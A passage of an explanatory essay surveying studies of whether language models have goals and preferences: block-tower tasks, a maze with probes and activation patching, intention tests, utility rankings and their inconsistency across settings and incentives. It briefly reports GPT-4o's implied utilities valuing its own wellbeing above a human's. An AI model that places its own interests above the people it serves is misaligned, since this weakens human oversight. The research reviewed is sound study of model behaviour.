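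Scores can also be negative. If a separate test had shown that the avoider could predict the levers as well as the seeker, the avoider would score (0.1 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5) = −1 in the environment where the same lever always gives the reward.

Three other tasks work in the same way. In one, the model is given the blocks' heights and has to divide them into two towers as equal in height as possible, which takes thought but no measuring. In another, the model also has to build the towers, with a 20% chance that any command goes wrong and a 20% chance of an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The last task combines all the others.

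Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built a poor pair of towers without doing so.

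Gemini 2.0 Flash built slightly taller towers when told to "really go for it", and shorter ones when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it did much worse than the simulation predicted.

The models might have done worse on larger tasks only because the conversations were longer. To check, Everitt and colleagues had the Gemini models do the smaller jobs one at a time in a single long conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the whole task, so length isn't the full explanation. In the logs, the models nearly always had the right approach, so not knowing what to do isn't a good explanation either.

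A system can also fail to combine its abilities because it doesn't anticipate its own later choices. *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2026) gives the example of a runner choosing between a ridge and a forest path. The ridge leads to a fork where one branch always wins and the other ends in a chasm. The forest path wins 75% of the time. A predictor that treats the fork as a coin toss gives the ridge only a 50% chance, so it favours the forest, even though it would take the winning branch if it reached the fork. Karwowski and Douglas prove that retraining such a system on its own actions reduces the problem. It is still unclear how far this applies to chatbots.

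A more serious problem is that the models may have had other aims. Developers often train them to be brief and to finish promptly, so a model that stops measuring may be giving up some height to finish sooner. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they measure only how far a model pursues the goal in its prompt. They also left out reasoning models, because these kept making up the environment's replies, so the scores are a poor guide to current agents. The more lasting result is that the models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score measures something fairly general about them, at least when they are stacking blocks.

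The score in these tests measures a model's behaviour against the goal the designers intended. Someone who equates goals with reward can read the score as the share of achievable reward that a model collects, and would say that its goal is the same whatever it scores. On the view that goals are for predicting behaviour, "it wants a fairly tall tower without much delay" is probably a better description than "it wants the tallest tower". The tests don't examine the model's internal states. They offer slight evidence of desire on the action-based theory, because models with higher scores were generally also more persistent at rebuilding a tower that fell down, but none if desire requires pleasure.

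### A maze with a useless key

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined both a model's behaviour and its internal activity. They gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b a text grid that marked its position, the goal and the walls, and asked it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The model chose one move at a time. On the smallest grids, which were 7 squares across, 97.3% of its moves were on a shortest route, compared with 78.7% on grids 15 squares across.

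The researchers then reflected each grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, exchanged its rows and columns, or swapped the start with the goal. These changes should make no difference to a system that is trying to reach the goal, and none had a statistically significant effect on the model's performance. This is good evidence that the model was not relying on a habit like the CoinRun agents' running to the right, which would fail badly in a reflected maze.

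Other grids contained a key as well as a goal. When a locked door blocked the way, the model had to fetch the key first, and it reached the goal every time. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67.3% of the time.

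Langosco and colleagues' agents also collected keys they didn't need, but those agents had been earning rewards with keys. Arghal and colleagues suggest that gpt-oss-20b associates keys with progress because of the games described in its training text. The instructions, which explained that keys open doors, may also have contributed. Either way, assuming that the model wants to reach the goal predicts most of what it does, and adding a weak attraction to keys predicts some of its mistakes.

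### Reading a map inside the model

Arghal and colleagues also trained probes to predict facts from the model's activations, the numbers it calculates as it processes an input. Gilg and colleagues did the same with Gemma. If a probe succeeds on new inputs, the activations contain information about the fact it predicts.

Researchers gave a probe the activations from the end of the prompt, along with the coordinates of a square, and trained it to identify what was there. Repeating this for every square produced a map. On grids 11 squares across, the probe was correct about 75.7% of the time. A simpler probe, which could only take weighted sums of the activations, was correct 39.1% of the time. The map often spread the goal over several neighbouring squares, but the probe's best guess was on average less than two steps from the true position.

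A second probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time from the activations just before the model began its written reasoning, and 66.5% of the time from those just after, compared with 25% for guessing. It got the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases from the earlier activations, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. So the model encodes some information about moves beyond the next one, but the probe usually couldn't recover a whole route.

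The map might explain some of the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of its wrong moves would have been right if the probe's map had been accurate. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the failures come from an imprecise representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible, but some wrong moves would fit the map by chance, because two of the four directions often lead towards the goal on an open grid. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the real grid better than they fitted the map.

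Finding a goal with a probe doesn't show that the goal guides the model's actions. Here the prompt gave the goal's position, and a model asked only to describe the grid would presumably encode it too. A useful control would be to tell the model to avoid the marked square. If the probe still found the square just as easily, it would be detecting the square's position rather than the model's goal.

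Testing whether a system uses some information requires changing that information. In activation patching, researchers run a model on two inputs and copy activations from one run into the other. Arghal and colleagues used pairs of grids that called for different moves because the goal or the model's position had changed. In 456 attempts, copying the activations at any one of three layers never changed the model's move. Copying them at every layer did change the move, but only when they were copied at the text of the grid or immediately before the answer. Copying everything the model has computed about a grid is almost the same as showing it the other grid, and copying everything just before the answer may only transfer a decision the model has already made.

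This study comes closest to measuring a represented goal. It supports the first condition for a goal inside an agent, that something stands for an outcome, but it doesn't establish the third, that changing only that state redirects the agent. Evidence for the third condition can be obtained, since Gilg and colleagues changed which tasks Gemma chose by pushing its activations in one direction. If the goal is defined as the reward, the probes describe part of the solution. If goals require desire, the blurred map has the same weakness as the satnav, because marking a destination doesn't show that the system wants to reach it.

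### When the outcome is already certain

Researchers can also guarantee an outcome from outside the model and see whether its behaviour changes. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* that if it does, the system intended to cause that outcome. Suppose a user reports a heart attack, and a model tells them to call an ambulance. If the model intended to get an ambulance to the user, it should give different advice, such as to take aspirin, when the user adds that one is already on its way.

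Ward and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice questions that GPT-4 wrote. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones, and GPT-4 and the largest Claude, Llama and Mistral models scored nearly perfectly on helpful intentions. But a model could pass just by imitating people, who rarely tell someone to call an ambulance that is already coming. Ward and colleagues define intention by behaviour. Their results support attributing goals to models to predict their behaviour, but someone who thinks intentions are inner states or require desires could accept all the results and still deny that the models intended anything.

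### Do a model's choices form a ranking?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for preferences that nobody had put in the prompt. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, drawing each pair from a list of 500. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. They repeated each question and presented the options in both orders, because models sometimes favour the first one.

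They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the choices. Each outcome, x, gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers:

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

Here Φ gives the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below a given number. If both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time when x is 1 point better than y, and about 98% of the time when x is 2 points better.

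Larger models' preferences fitted a single ranking better. One test measured how often a model preferred x to y, y to z, and z to x. Choosing by coin toss would produce such a cycle in 25% of triples, but the largest models produced one in under 1%. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible results, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions require.

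Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in AI "in a meaningful sense".

This consistency isn't enough to show that the models want these outcomes, since a supermarket's price list is perfectly transitive too. Mazeika and colleagues also trained probes that could predict utilities from activations. This suggests that the models encode something like a ranking, but it has the same limitation as the probe's map. When models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest ones named their highest-utility option over 60% of the time. This is better evidence because it involves a new kind of question, but the models were still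 only naming a choice.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that models' preferences are less consistent than they look. If a model prefers a new library to a new swimming pool, it should also prefer a better library to the same pool. They took 100 outcomes, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. A model passed a comparison if improving the outcome never made the model less likely to choose it.

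| Model | Passes without reasoning | Passes with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped every model, and the largest model wasn't the most consistent. The test is strict, because one small dip anywhere among the seven versions counts as a failure, so the failures in the table don't show that the preferences are random. The test is also lenient in one way, since a model that rejected every version of the library would pass. The table does show that a ranking of fixed options can miss inconsistencies that appear when the options change slightly.

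### The same choice in a Reddit post

People seldom ask a model to choose between A and B without any context. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between two options while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and compared the results with those from asking the question alone.

The broad order of the 50 outcomes hardly changed between settings. The average correlation between the rankings in two settings was 0.96, where 1 would mean an identical order. Saving lives stayed above receiving money, for example. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings, and the rate at which a model would exchange one outcome for another typically differed by a factor of 2.47 between settings. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing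 one death for six of the seven world regions where the death might occur, but it did so for none of them in the Reddit post, the news article or the bare question.

In a related test on choices between countries, Llama-3.3-70B's answers differed significantly in 37% of comparisons between settings but in only 10% of tests of rephrased questions.

Wording can still change which option a model picks when the choice is close. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024) examines a question about two flights, in which adding "only" before a $200 price raised the probability that the model Muse Glimmer would choose the cheaper one from 0.438 to 0.531. Across 1,024 versions of the question, however, the word raised the probability in 347 and lowered it in 429. A researcher who tested just the original wording would have wrongly concluded that "only" generally raises the probability. These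 results are compatible with Trhlik and colleagues' if models have fairly stable preferences between very different outcomes and hardly any between similar ones.

A model that chooses differently in a new setting hasn't necessarily changed its preferences. Someone ghostwriting a Reddit post may choose what its readers would like, and Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate shifts in a model's preferences from shifts in its estimate of what the user expects. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, had six models estimate how much a person would value various flights, apartments and hotels, and found that no single utility function fitted the answers. The models were estimating somebody else's preferences, so the inconsistency may just mean that they are bad at giving consistent estimates.

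### Offering a model what it prefers

A model that wants an outcome should work harder to get it. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested this with seven models. The researchers first had each model choose between outcomes such as saving people of different nationalities, saving animals and adopting various policies. Rankings fitted to some of these choices predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing.

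Each model then wrote essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for an imaginary competition. Each model was told that if its work won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which was sometimes one the model ranked high and sometimes one it ranked low. Three other language models judged pairs of entries without knowing what had been promised.

| What Zhou and Ackerman compared | How often the first entry won |
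|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Told to try hard against not told | 76.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" against told it is "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. Larger differences in utility didn't help, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't produce better work than offering nothing. The models wrote better when told to try hard, so they weren't already at their limit. Their work also got worse when winning would lead to a harmful outcome, so the consequences of winning had some effect.

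The models might not have believed that a sponsor existed, or they might have learned that the quality of their help shouldn't depend on their own preferences. The instruction to try hard may also have acted partly as a request for more elaborate writing, since it made the failure reports about 66 words longer. Even with these caveats, the ranking predicted the models' choices very well but had no effect on their effort.

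Other behaviour follows the rankings more closely. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted what donation advice they gave and which requests they refused, though results on task performance were mixed. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses preferences inferred from models' answers to questions to predict their choices in the last round of several games, where there are no later moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model would get for itself.

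To someone who treats goals as rewards, these experiments test whether one number could describe a model's choices. One number could approximately describe choices among a fixed list of outcomes in a fixed setting, but it would have to change with the setting, and nobody trained the model on it. Someone who uses goals for prediction can say that a model prefers saving lives to receiving money, but shouldn't use the ranking to predict how well the model will write an essay. A defender of inner goals would want to change the ranking encoded in the model and see whether its behaviour in games and writing tasks also changed.

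Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these methods don't find "desires" of the kind that motivate animals. This is reasonable on the action-based theory, because a model that wanted to save 1,000 lives, and believed a better essay would save them, should have written a better essay. On the theory that to desire something is to represent it as good, a model could still have the desire without acting on it, just as a person may think a charity is excellent but never donate to it. Zhou and Ackerman also didn't test the most advanced models or use long tasks, which would give a preference more opportunities to affect what a model does.
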